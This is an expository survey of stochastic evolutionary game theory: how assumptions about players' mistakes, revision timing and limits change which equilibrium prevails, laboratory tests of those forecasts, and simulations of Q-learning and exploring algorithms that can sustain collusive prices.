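Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, prove that if mistake rates may differ between states, every invariant distribution of the chain without mistakes is the limit of invariant distributions with mistakes, for some choice of rates that all go to zero. In the dormitory without mistakes, every mixture of the states with 0 and 10 users is an invariant distribution, so suitably chosen rare mistakes can produce any split of time between the two systems.

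With two resting points, the proof needs only a continuity argument. Suppose students slip with probability xη when system 1 is the best reply and (1 − x)η when system 2 is, where η is small and x is between 0 and 1. If x is close to 0, students on system 1 almost never slip, so the dormitory spends nearly all its time there. If x is close to 1, it spends nearly all its time on system 2. The share of time spent on each system changes continuously with x, so it takes every value in between, however small η is. With more resting points, Bergin and Lipman use a fixed-point theorem instead. They assume only that the chain is irreducible, that its probabilities change continuously with the mistake rates, and that moves out of a state depend only on that state's rate.

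They illustrate the result with this game:

| | Partner uses 1 | Partner uses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player uses 1** | 8 | 0 |
| **Player uses 2** | 4 | 6 |

Everyone earns more if all use strategy 1, but strategy 1 is the best reply only if more than 60% of the others use it. With 100 players, 40 simultaneous mistakes are enough to move play from strategy 1 to strategy 2, and 61 are needed to move it back. If every mistake has probability ε, strategy 2 prevails as ε goes to zero. If instead the probability is ε where strategy 2 is the best reply and ε^a where strategy 1 is, leaving strategy 1 has a probability of order ε^(40a) and leaving strategy 2 has one of order ε^61. Strategy 1 then prevails if a is above 61/40. For example, if the probability of a mistake is 1% where strategy 2 is the best reply, it must be below about 0.09% where strategy 1 is. If mistakes are experiments, Bergin and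 Lipman find it plausible that they are rarer where strategy 1 is the best reply, because players who already earn 8, the highest payoff in the game, have little reason to experiment.

The reversal survives in the limit only if the two rates go to zero at different speeds. If one is always a tenth of the other, the number of mistakes still decides which state is stochastically stable. In the dormitory, slip probabilities of 10% on system 1 and 1% on system 2 put system 2 in use 82% of the time, but 1% and 0.1% put it in use only 0.56% of the time. At realistic mistake rates, then, even a fixed ratio can overturn the forecast. (Among imitators with rare mutations, a fixed ratio matters even in the limit, since one mutation can be enough to overturn a custom.)

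Bergin and Lipman conclude that modellers need to explain what mistakes are and why people make them. Without that explanation, they see no reason to prefer equal mistake rates to any other assumption.

### Mistakes that depend on what they cost

In *Evolution and Refinement with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (Weibull and van Damme, 1999), players can make mistakes less likely by taking more care. Because care takes effort, they take more of it when more is at stake. In this model the results of Kandori, Mailath and Rob hold again, and so do Young's under some further conditions.

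The reason is that in a symmetric two-strategy coordination game, a player who makes a lone mistake always loses more at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the dormitory, a student who picks the other system by mistake loses 2 if everyone else uses system 1, but only 1 if everyone else uses system 2. As Weibull and van Damme put it, the basin of the risk-dominant equilibrium is both larger and deeper. They add that this intuition does not apply to asymmetric games. Kolstad argues in *Evolution with endogenous mutations* that the result does not require that avoiding mistakes take effort, and that it comes from players paying attention to the payoffs they would lose.

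In Bergin and Lipman's game, a player who makes a mistake loses 4 when everyone else uses strategy 1 and 6 when everyone else uses strategy 2. Players who respond to losses should therefore make fewer mistakes on strategy 2, whereas the players Bergin and Lipman describe make fewer on strategy 1 because they earn more there. The dispute is largely about whether people's mistakes depend on how much they earn or on how much they would lose by making one. Laboratory experiments can help settle this.

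Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, looks for a condition on the noise that preserves the usual results, and arrives at *skew-symmetry*. Under this condition, the odds of choosing one strategy over another depend only on the difference in their payoffs, and reversing the difference inverts the odds. If a player chooses one strategy with odds of 20 to 1 when its payoff is higher by 2, the player must choose the other with the same odds when that one's payoff is higher by 2. The probability of a mistake can depend on how much payoff the player loses, but not on which strategy the player chooses by mistake. Best response with mistakes and logit choice both meet the condition, but Bergin and Lipman's state-dependent mistake rates do not.

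The product formula for players who revise one at a time shows why the condition works. The ratio of the share of "everyone uses strategy 1" to the share of "everyone uses strategy 2" is the product, over the steps between them, of the odds of choosing strategy 1. When players meet in random pairs, the payoff difference changes linearly with the number of people using strategy 1. States at equal distances above and below the border therefore have opposite payoff differences, and their odds multiply to one. The states left unpaired all lie in the wider basin, so they favor that basin's strategy, which is the risk-dominant one.

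In Norman's (2003) *The Evolution of Coordination under Inertia*, mistakes arise from a cost of changing strategy that varies randomly between players and over time. The resulting mistake rates differ between states, but the risk-dominant equilibrium still prevails. Norman attributes this to skew-symmetry and finds that the condition is crucial even when all players revise at once.

### Wide basins and deep basins

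If payoffs are not linear in the share of players choosing each action, the states on the two sides of the border no longer cancel in pairs, and two rules that both satisfy Blume's condition can give opposite predictions. Sandholm shows this with a stag hunt among 100 players in which hunting hare always yields 2 and hunting stag yields 7x², where x is the share who hunt stag. Stag is the better choice once x exceeds √(2/7), or about 53.5%, so hare has the slightly wider basin.

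Suppose first that a revising player chooses at random 10% of the time, so that 5% of choices are mistakes. Of the 100 steps from nobody hunting stag to everybody hunting it, 53 multiply the weight by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. The step that crosses the border leaves the weight unchanged, and the other 46 multiply it by 19. Everyone hunting hare is therefore 19⁷, or about 890 million, times as common as everyone hunting stag. Sandholm finds nearly all the probability on states with at least 88 hare hunters.

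If the same players use logit choice with a noise level of 0.25, or β = 4, the odds of choosing stag are exp(4(7x² − 2)). Multiplying the 100 ratios shows that "everyone hunts stag" is about 10^60 times as common as "everyone hunts hare".

The forecasts differ because leaving the stag equilibrium takes fewer mistakes than leaving the hare equilibrium, but each mistake loses more on average. A player who hunts hare while everyone else hunts stag loses 5, and one who hunts stag while everyone else hunts hare loses 2. The average loss from a mistake over the whole basin is about 2.2 in stag's basin and 1.3 in hare's. The forecast under best response with mistakes depends only on the width of each basin, which is 46.5% of the states for stag and 53.5% for hare. The forecast under logit choice depends on the width times the average loss, which is 1.05 for stag and 0.71 for hare.

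Sandholm compares these rules with probit choice, in which players add a normally distributed random shock to each payoff and choose the higher total. Expensive mistakes are even rarer under probit choice than under logit choice. If hunting stag pays sx² instead of 7x², the three rules switch from hare to stag at different values of s as the noise vanishes in a large population:

| Rule | Exponent in the probability of a mistake that loses d | Stag prevails if |
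|---|---|---|
| Best response with mistakes | the same for every d | s > 8 |
| Logit | proportional to d | s > 6 |
| Probit | proportional to d² | s > 5.4 (approximately) |

Sandholm also gives a condition under which all rules of this kind agree. For every possible margin, the favored strategy must lead by at least that margin in at least as many states as the other strategy does. Stag meets this condition if s is at least 8, and hare meets it if s is at most 4. When s is between 4 and 8, predicting the outcome requires knowing how people make mistakes as well as the exact payoffs.

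With three or more strategies, the comparison is harder. If all mistakes are equally likely, the modeller only has to count them. Otherwise, the modeller has to find the most likely sequence of mistakes leading from one equilibrium to another, which may pass through states in which some players use a third strategy. In *Large Deviations and Stochastic Stability in the Small Noise Double Limit, I*, Sandholm and Staudigl (2014) show that when the noise is tiny and the population large, finding this sequence becomes a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system. They solve it for some games with three strategies in a companion paper.

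### Revising one at a time or together

With fixed mistake probabilities, the timing of revisions makes little difference to the forecast. In the dormitory, system 1 is about 740 times as common as system 2 if one student revises per period and about 1,400 times as common if all do. Under logit choice, however, timing can change which equilibrium prevails, an effect Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Nick Netzer examined in 2010.

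In the stag hunt with s = 5.5 and 100 players, stag is the better choice if at least 61 players hunt it. Under logit choice, the probability of a series of mistakes falls exponentially with the total payoff they lose, so we can compare the smallest total loss needed to leave each equilibrium.

| | One player revises at a time | All players revise together |
|---|---|---|
| **Total loss needed to leave hare** | about 80 | about 121 |
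| **Total loss needed to leave stag** | about 64 | about 131 |
| **Prevails as noise vanishes** | hare | stag |

If players revise one at a time, each mistake reduces the loss from the next one, because more players are already using the other strategy. If they all revise together, they can't see each other's mistakes until the next period. Leaving hare then takes about 60 mistakes that lose 2 each. Leaving stag in a single period would take 40 mistakes that lose 3.5 each, or 140 in total. Leaving stag over two periods takes a slightly smaller total loss. About 20 players make mistakes that lose 3.5 each, and in the next period, with 80 players still hunting stag, about 40 make mistakes that lose about 1.5 each. Simultaneous revision favors stag because it doubles the total loss needed to leave stag but raises the loss needed to leave hare by only half.

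This comparison holds for very low noise. At higher noise levels, the number of ways to choose who makes the mistakes also matters. This number can favor leaving stag, because different players can make the mistakes in each of the two periods.

### The order of limits

Forecasts often assume that mistakes are very rare and the population is very large, and the prediction can depend on which limit is taken first. Sandholm illustrates this with an example, adapted from Binmore and Samuelson, of imitators in a coexistence game. Strategy 1 earns 3 against strategy 0 and 1 against itself, while strategy 0 earns 2 against strategy 1 and 1 against itself, so in equilibrium two thirds of players use strategy 1. Players copy others at a rate that increases with the others' payoffs, and they also switch at a small rate ε regardless of payoffs.

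| Players | ε | Long-run distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | widely spread around 64% on strategy 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | closely concentrated around 63% |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.6% of the time everyone uses strategy 1; otherwise around 68% |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 82.9% of the time everyone uses strategy 1 |

If the population grows without limit first and ε then goes to zero, the distribution concentrates on the equilibrium, where two thirds of the population use strategy 1. If ε goes to zero first, it concentrates on the state where everyone uses strategy 1, whatever the size of the population.

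Between the last two rows, the odds that everyone uses strategy 1 rise a hundredfold, from about 0.048:1 to 4.8:1, because only a mutation can end a uniform state and mutations are a hundred times rarer. A mixed population becomes uniform only by chance, which is exponentially less likely in a larger population. With 100 players, the odds are even when ε is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. With 200 players, the same formula gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻¹².

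For noisy best replies in games with two strategies, Sandholm proves that the same states are selected whether the noise goes to zero first or the population goes to infinity first. Leaving a resting point takes a number of mistakes proportional to the population, so the logarithm of a state's share is roughly the population size divided by the noise level, times a number that depends only on the payoffs, the rule and the state.

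The order of limits also explains why two models of coordination make different predictions. In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo found in 1996 that the equilibrium with the highest payoffs prevails if players meet in random pairs and respond to the payoffs they received. This holds for any finite number of rounds between revisions, even though with many rounds chance in the pairings has almost no effect on average payoffs.

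Luck in matching still matters if mistakes are rare enough. Suppose two players switch by mistake to the higher-payoff strategy and happen to be matched with each other in every round. They get higher payoffs than anyone else, so the others adopt their strategy. More rounds make this coincidence less likely, but its probability doesn't depend on the mistake rate. When mistakes are extremely rare, an escape that needs two mistakes and a lot of luck is therefore more likely than one that needs a third of the population to make mistakes. *Random matching in adaptive dynamics* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2009) shows that, for almost all payoffs, the two models give the same prediction if the mistake rate stays fixed while the number of rounds grows.

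### Noise that depends on what players earn

Because the muddlers in Binmore and Samuelson's model abandon a strategy when their payoff disappoints them, the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one that pays everyone most, sometimes prevails over the risk-dominant one. Suppose that hunting stag pays 4 with another stag hunter and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always pays 2.2. Stag is better only if more than 55% of players hunt it, so hare is risk-dominant. Suppose also that a player who reconsiders abandons a strategy with probability (4.1 − average payoff)/10 and then copies a random member of the population.

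A player who reconsiders gives up stag 1% of the time when everyone hunts stag, and gives up hare 19% of the time when everyone hunts hare. With 100 players and rare mutations, the product formula makes "everyone hunts stag" about six million times as common as "everyone hunts hare", whereas best response with mistakes would favor hare.

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, build a learning rule on this kind of dependence. Each player holds a belief about how the others play and replies to it by logit choice. After a long stretch of play, called an epoch, each player may test the belief against what the others did. If the test rejects the belief, the player draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the player still *explores*, or draws a new belief anyway, with probability ξ^f(u), where ξ is a small number, u is the payoff the player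 expects, and f is an increasing function. Players who expect higher payoffs therefore explore less.

Beliefs come from a finite grid, and every player has some chance of drawing any belief after any epoch. The chain can therefore move from any state to any other in one step, so it has a unique invariant distribution. As ξ goes to zero, the chain spends almost all its time in states where the players' beliefs are nearly correct, which are approximate Nash equilibria. The equilibria that prevail are those in which the worst-off player, as measured by f(u), does best.

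Play can leave an equilibrium once one player explores and the new behavior contradicts everyone else's beliefs. The others then also draw new beliefs, and play can end up at any other equilibrium. The exponent of ξ for leaving is the lowest f(u) among the players, whatever the destination. In the tree formula, a tree for a given equilibrium contains one exit from each of the others, so the total exponent is lowest for the equilibrium that is hardest to leave. If every player explored at the same rate whatever they earned, all the approximate equilibria would have the same total, and play would spend a positive share of the time at each.

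Yang and Wu apply the rule to a stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0. With f(u) = u, the lowest payoff is 4 when both players hunt stag and 3 when both hunt hare, so they hunt stag nearly all the time, although hare is risk-dominant. In another example, two players choose between the opera and football. At the opera, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1, and at football the payoffs are reversed. If both use f(u) = u, the two outcomes tie. If player 2 is harder to satisfy and uses f(u) = u − 0.1 instead, football alone is stochastically stable, which gives player 2 the higher payoff.

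The noise may have to be extremely small before the prediction is close to this limit. If the pair is equally likely to settle on either outcome after leaving one, player 2's small change leads to football only about 61% of the time at ξ = 0.01 and about 91% at ξ = 10⁻¹⁰.

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* extends the rule to games that repeat indefinitely and to players who see only noisy signals of what others do. Its main application is to competing firms that use such learning algorithms to choose how much to produce. For example, two firms might have no costs, choose whole-number quantities and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output.

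If each firm produces 4, neither can gain by changing its output alone, and each earns 16. This is the competitive outcome, called the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. If each produces 3, each earns 18, the most they can earn together. But a firm that cheats by producing 4 or 5 while the other produces 3 earns 20.

Suppose both firms produce 3 unless they have seen cheating in the last two periods, in which case they produce 4. A firm that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 2 in each of the next two periods, so cheating is unprofitable unless the firm discounts the future heavily. Colluding in this way is therefore an equilibrium, and each firm earns more than 16. Producing 4 forever is also an equilibrium, but the learning process leaves it more easily because firms explore more when they earn less.

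The paper proves that if firms are patient enough, remember enough past periods and see accurate enough signals, the learning parameters can be chosen so that every stochastically stable outcome is collusive, meaning that every firm earns more than the competitive benchmark. With identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to monopoly profits. No firm's algorithm is designed to maximize joint profit. A longer memory never lowers the worst-off firm's value in the prevailing outcome, as the firms estimate it, because a firm that remembers six periods can still use any rule based on the last five.

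These results apply in the limit of vanishing exploration, for firms that know their own payoff functions and start and end their epochs together. The number of states grows quickly with the length of memory, so the method is limited to small games for now.

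## Predicted fractions against observed play

Bergin and Lipman showed that suitably chosen mistake rates can produce almost any split of time between two customs. Predicted time shares are therefore easy to match to a historical record if someone picks the rates after seeing it.

### What a fair test needs

The forecaster has to choose the regions before looking at the data. In the nine-state model of driving, three reasonable definitions of "the convention is right" have long-run shares of 40.4%, 44.9% and 49.0%, so choosing the definition afterwards gives the forecaster three chances to match the data.

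The noise level should come from data other than the play being forecast. Goeree and Holt (2005) show how to do this in *An experimental study of costly coordination*. Students in pairs each chose an effort between 110 and 170 and earned the lower of the two efforts minus a cost per unit of their own effort. The cost was 0.25 in three sessions and 0.75 in three others. At either cost, any effort that both students choose is an equilibrium, because a student who raises effort alone pays for effort that doesn't raise the minimum, and one who lowers it alone loses more than they save. So if students make best replies without noise, there is no reason to expect effort to differ between the two costs.

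A player who works one unit too hard loses 0.25 at the low effort cost and 0.75 at the high one, so if costlier mistakes are rarer, efforts should be higher at the low cost. Efforts started near the middle of the range at both costs, and by the fifth of ten periods they were higher at the low cost. Goeree and Holt then estimated a single noise parameter from these games and used it to predict behavior in six new sessions with groups of three.

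The forecast must also allow for the length of the history, since laboratory sessions rarely last more than a few hundred periods. If the dormitory started on system 2 and played for 200 periods, its expected share of time there would be 36% rather than the long-run 0.071%, and about one dormitory in 13 would not leave it in that time. A tester would have to compare the 36% with the average over many dormitories, because the 2,000 decisions that ten students make over 200 periods form only one history.

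### How people make mistakes

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, had twelve groups of twenty students in Hong Kong play a coordination game for 200 periods. Students earned more when more of the others chose the same action, but some preferred everyone to choose a and the rest preferred b. In the first of three versions, eleven students earned 0.57 if everyone chose a and 0.43 if everyone chose b, while the other nine earned 0.33 and 0.67. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose a, for everyone to choose b, or for each student to choose the action they prefer.

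More than 92% of choices were best replies to play in the previous period. The rest were enough to move every group from one basin of attraction to another 5 to 27 times per session.

Lim and Neary give the stochastically stable equilibrium when mistakes are equally likely everywhere, when they follow logit choice, and when they are *intentional*, meaning that people deviate only towards the action their own camp prefers.

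| Version | Equally likely mistakes | Logit choice | Intentional mistakes | Where play ended up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | all b | all b | all b | all b |
| **2** | all a | all a | all b | all a |
| **3** | all a | all b | all b | all a |

The model with equally likely mistakes predicts all three outcomes, but this is weak evidence for it. Its predictions differ from those of logit choice only in version 3, and all the predictions are for vanishing noise, whereas these students deviated in 7.6% of their choices.

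The students' mistakes were not equally likely. When a was the best reply, students who preferred a deviated 1% to 7% of the time, depending on the version, and students who preferred b deviated 18% to 35% of the time. This pattern fits intentional mistakes, but it also fits mistakes that are rarer when students lose more by making them. In version 1, when everyone else chooses a, a student who deviates loses 0.57 if they prefer a and 0.33 if they prefer b.

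Lim and Neary tried to isolate the effect of cost by relating deviations to the payoffs of the best reply and of the alternative. Under logit choice, a higher payoff for the best reply should make deviations rarer, and a higher payoff for the alternative should make them more common. No session showed both effects. In the data as a whole, deviations were rarer when the best reply paid more, but the alternative's payoff made no clear difference. (When nearly everyone chooses the same action, the alternative pays close to nothing, so there is little variation from which to estimate its effect.)

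Other experiments support the view that mistakes depend on payoffs. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, report that 96% of choices were best replies and that players deviated less often when doing so lost them more. Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, also found that mistakes depended on payoffs, and that they leaned towards what the player's own side preferred. They prove that when mistakes have both properties, two sides dividing a gain reach the egalitarian solution, in which both gain equally, whereas mistakes that ignore payoffs lead to other standard bargaining solutions.

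Two further findings conflict with the usual chain. Lim and Neary's students deviated 46% to 56% of the time after a deviation, but only 3% to 4% after a best reply. Some said in exit surveys that they had deviated to show they were unhappy with the current outcome. The chain's state therefore needs to include more than the number of students playing each strategy, because the next period also depends on who has just deviated. Deviations also became rarer over the 200 periods, so the transition probabilities were not fixed.

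Mäs and Nax found little sign that deviations cluster in time, but they found that some people deviate more than others. These differences affect the prediction even if the average rate is right. If five dormitory students deviate with probability 0.18 and the other five with probability 0.02, the average is still 0.1. But seven simultaneous deviations must include at least two from the second group, so the chance of leaving system 1 falls from 0.0000091 to 0.0000011. The chance of leaving system 2 falls only from 1.28% to 0.90%. The long-run share of system 2 is then 0.012%, a sixth of the share predicted from the average alone.

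Some forecasts don't require knowing exactly how people make mistakes. Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, compares mirrored situations. In the dormitory, these would be a student on system 1 who sees four others on system 2, and a student on system 2 who sees four others on system 1. If the second student is always at least as likely to switch, and stays so when even more students use system 1, then everyone using system 1 is stochastically stable. This is true even if some students follow best replies, others use logit choice, and others imitate, as long as each rule meets the condition.

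### Predicting a group from its members' mistakes

*Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) used the experiments that Mäs and Nax had analyzed to test forecasts for whole groups. In each group, twenty people formed a ring on a computer network, each linked to the two nearest people on either side. In each of 150 rounds, everyone chose red or blue. They earned 1 for each neighbor who chose the same color, plus a bonus for choosing their own favorite color, which was 1 in some groups and 3 in others. Favorites alternated around the ring.

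If everyone chooses their favorite, each person matches two neighbors, and nobody gains by switching at either bonus. Best replies without mistakes therefore predict that the mixed pattern will last. Mäs and Helbing estimated a logit β of 1.5 from the participants' choices, which gives these probabilities for a mistake:

| Situation | Bonus 1 | Bonus 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone on their favorite** | 18% (loses 1) | 1.1% (loses 3) |
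| **Everyone on red, person prefers blue** | 1.1% (loses 3) | 18% (loses 1) |

As in the dormitory under simultaneous logit choice, the ratio of two states' long-run shares equals the ratio of the probabilities of jumping between them. To jump from the mixed pattern to all red, the ten people who prefer blue must all make a mistake while no one else does. With a bonus of 1, all red is about 200 billion times as common as the mixed pattern. With a bonus of 3, the mixed pattern is nearly 2 trillion times as common as all red.

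The groups behaved as predicted. With a bonus of 1, all three groups quickly left the mixed pattern and stayed on one color until the end. With a bonus of 3, all three kept the mixed pattern throughout. The value of β came from the same experiments, so this was not a fully fair test, but Mäs and Helbing report that the predictions change little with other values of β.

The forecast failed on a second network, where everyone was linked to four people with the other favorite color. If everyone starts on their favorite, nobody matches a neighbor, so everyone's best reply is to switch. They still match no neighbors after switching, so they all switch back, and the cycle repeats. With a bonus of 1, the logit model predicts that this oscillation will last for all 150 rounds, but all three groups soon settled on one color. The participants could see their neighbors alternating, so they stopped assuming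 that the neighbors would repeat their last choice.

The model's long-run shares would not have predicted this either. In the model, each person responds only to people with the other favorite color, so the chain splits into two independent processes. One contains the blue-lovers' choices in even rounds and the red-lovers' choices in odd rounds, and the other contains the remaining choices. By symmetry, each process is mostly red half the time and mostly blue half the time. The group plays one color when the processes agree and oscillates when they disagree, so the model predicts oscillation about half the time in the long run. The groups behaved differently because they used a different learning rule, and a better estimate of the noise would not have improved the prediction.

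### When play goes round in circles

If best replies form a cycle, the forecast can be an average over the cycle. Consider rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 120, a tie 90 and a loss 0. In the only equilibrium, each strategy has a share of one third. Suppose that at every moment a small fraction of a large population switches to the current best reply. The population then moves towards that strategy until another becomes the best reply.

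In the long run, the population's path is a triangle. On each side, the shares of the two strategies that nobody is adopting shrink by the same factor λ. By symmetry, the shares at each corner are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ². The path turns where two strategies have equal payoffs, which requires 3λ² − 4λ + 1 = 0. The solution λ = 1 is the equilibrium, and λ = 1/3 gives the triangle, whose corners have shares of 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13.

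Averaged over time, each strategy still has a share of one third, as in the equilibrium. But 74% of the time, more than half of the population uses the same strategy, which never happens in equilibrium. An observer who records only averages would conclude that the population is in equilibrium.

Lloyd Shapley described cycles of this kind in 1964. In 2009, Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins proposed the time average of the Shapley polygon as a forecast. They showed that if players give more weight to recent experience, the time average of play often converges even though beliefs keep cycling.

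Testing this forecast against the equilibrium requires a game in which the two differ. In 2010, Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Hopkins added a fourth strategy, called Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Dumb earns 90 against each of the other three strategies and 0 against itself, while each of the others earns 20 against Dumb. In equilibrium, half of the population plays Dumb. But on the triangle, the best of the other three always earns an average of 90 against the mix of those three. If a share d of the population plays Dumb, the best reply therefore earns 20d more than Dumb, so Dumb dies out and its share in the time average is zero.

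Cason and colleagues compared an unstable game with a stable one that had the same equilibrium. As the Shapley polygon predicts, in the unstable game with high stakes, participants played the strategy Dumb less often and play was further from equilibrium. But they played Dumb more often than predicted in every treatment.

In 2014, the same three economists had groups of eight play rock-paper-scissors in continuous time. Play cycled clearly when players could adjust only slowly. Average play was fairly close to equilibrium, and the polygon's average accounted for some regularities that the equilibrium did not. In 2015, Moshe Hoffman and colleagues reported on three rock-paper-scissors games that all have the same equilibrium, in which each action is played one-third of the time. Play was far from that equilibrium in the game where it is unstable under evolutionary models. As in the triangle,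 the distance of play from equilibrium was more informative than the equilibrium shares.

### Histories that happened once

Historians can't rerun a society, so they have to test a model against a single record, and even a long record is weak evidence about long-run time shares. Suppose one model implies that a single power dominates a region 90% of the time, another implies 80%, and both imply that such dominance lasts 200 years on average. Over 2,000 years, the observed share would typically differ from its long-run value by 4 percentage points in the first model and 8 in the second, so an observed share of 88% would be consistent with either. The historian also has to decide which centuries count as dominance, and usually does so already knowing what happened.

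Levine and Modica (2016), in *Dynamics in stochastic evolutionary models*, derive relative long-run probabilities and also predict how a change happens. In one example, five players have the dormitory's payoffs. One player reconsiders in each period and picks at random with a small probability ε. Leaving system 2 takes two mistakes and leaving system 1 takes three, so the average waits before leaving are of order 1/ε² and 1/ε³ periods, respectively.

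The count may move away from five users and return many times, but the final departure almost always takes the path with the fewest mistakes, through four, three, two and one users in that order. The count can pause on the way, except at two users, where staying would take another mistake. The final departure lasts a bounded number of periods on average, however rare mistakes are.

In the long run, the population spends exactly five times as much time at four users as at none, whatever ε is. But it makes frequent short visits to four users and rare long ones to zero.

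In Levine and Modica's model of competing societies, the resting points are hegemonies, in which one society controls all the resources. Each hegemony eventually falls and another rises. The theory implies that the old hegemony and the eventual winner do not trade places for long before the winner takes over. Levine and Modica illustrate this with the fall of the Qing dynasty and the rise of communism in China. A pattern across many falls could confirm the theory, but a single fall can't, since any irreducible chain allows one.

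In *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) let the disadvantaged group deviate intentionally from an unequal custom. In the standard model, such a custom ends through mistakes by the people who benefit from it, which they find hard to square with history, for example with the segregation of buses in the American South. In their model, a large disadvantaged group has more trouble ending a custom than a small one, just as a large dormitory takes longer to change systems. This could explain why some unequal customs last so long, but they designed the model to fit such cases, so those cases can't also be used to test it.

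### Learners that never stop exploring

Simulated players can produce far longer histories than people. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) simulate two algorithms that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each algorithm keeps a Q-value, an estimate of long-run payoff, for each move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. After every round, it shifts the Q-value of the move it made a fraction α of the way towards the sum of the payoff it received and the discounted Q-value of the best next move. With probability ε it picks a move at random, and otherwise it plays the move with the higher Q-value.

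In most studies of whether pricing algorithms learn to collude, exploration fades out and researchers then check which strategies the algorithms settled on. Meylahn and Schäfer keep the exploration rate ε and the learning rate α constant, because algorithms in a changing market have to keep learning. As a result, play never settles, so they measure cooperation by the share of time spent in cooperative pairs of strategies. This measure is also closer to what a regulator cares about, since the harm from high prices depends on how long they last.

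Their forecast compares two equilibria, one in which both players always defect and one in which both use win-stay, lose-shift. A player leaves an equilibrium when random fluctuations reverse the order of two Q-values, which is easiest where the gap between them is smallest. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore predict that cooperation dominates if the smallest gap is larger under win-stay, lose-shift. Let the payoffs be 1 for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The condition is then that the discount factor δ, the weight on the next round's payoff, exceeds

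δᶜ = 2(1 + P − R) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(1 + R − P)]).

For P = 0.1, R = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, this threshold is δ = 0.855. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium once δ exceeds 0.62. When δ is between 0.62 and 0.855, the algorithms can sustain cooperation but should spend most of their time defecting. Raising R to 0.8 lowers the first threshold to 0.54.

The formula uses nothing from the simulations, so the test is fair in that respect. Meylahn and Schäfer also checked whether 200 million periods were long enough. For each combination of α, ε and δ on a separate grid, they ran ten simulations, five from very different chosen Q-values and five from random ones. A combination passed if the shares of time spent in five common strategy pairs differed by less than 0.05 across all ten runs. Combinations with slow learning and rare exploration often failed, so the main simulations use only α and ε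 of at least 0.1. Meylahn and Schäfer chose this range using the agreement test, but they did not test each payoff combination in the main simulations, and some settings with δ = 0.85 are close to the limit.

The main grid has 13,680 parameter settings, again with ten runs each. Meylahn and Schäfer evaluate the boundary with the macro F1 score. For cooperation and defection separately, this score combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of actual cases that were predicted, then averages the results for the two outcomes. A perfect forecast scores 1, and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5. The boundary scores between 0.85 and 0.95 in most comparisons, and moving it in any direction lowers the score.

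The score depends on how one defines cooperation:

| An outcome counts as cooperative if | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| cooperative pairs take up more than half of the time spent in the five common pairs | about 0.91 to 0.92 |
| both players defect in less than half of the rounds | about 0.95 |
| both players cooperate in at least half of the rounds | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| both cooperate more than half as often as two win-stay, lose-shift players would | 0.7 to 0.9 |

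The third definition is demanding because exploration interrupts cooperation. With ε = 0.2, two players who always use win-stay, lose-shift both cooperate in only 67% of rounds. If they switched between that strategy and always defecting, they would need to use win-stay, lose-shift about three quarters of the time to both cooperate in half of the rounds. In many rounds near the boundary, only one player cooperates. Meylahn and Schäfer conclude that the boundary marks where defection stops dominating, not where full cooperation starts.

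The ergodic theorem for finite chains does not cover these learners. There are only 256 pairs of strategies, but the next pair depends on the exact Q-values, which vary continuously. In continuous models, noise can prevent long-run shares from existing. *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two players whose actions can be any real numbers. Without noise, play circles the equilibrium at a constant distance, but with noise the average squared distance grows without limit and there is no invariant distribution. In another game, where learning pulls play back towards the equilibrium, the same noise produces a bell-shaped invariant distribution around it.

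Q-values always lie between the lowest and highest payoffs. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that if α is small enough, the chain keeps returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy. They conjecture that the shares of time also converge to a single distribution. One route to a proof requires the chain's probabilities to change smoothly with the Q-values. It is unclear whether they do, because a player's preferred move changes abruptly when two Q-values cross.

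The simulations also use learning rates of 0.1 to 0.2, far above the explicit bound in the proof. Even if the gap between the Q-values were 1, the largest possible, the learning rate α would have to be below about 0.0003 at δ = 0.55, and lower still for more patient players. At the simulated rates, the evidence that the starting point stops mattering is the agreement between the ten runs.
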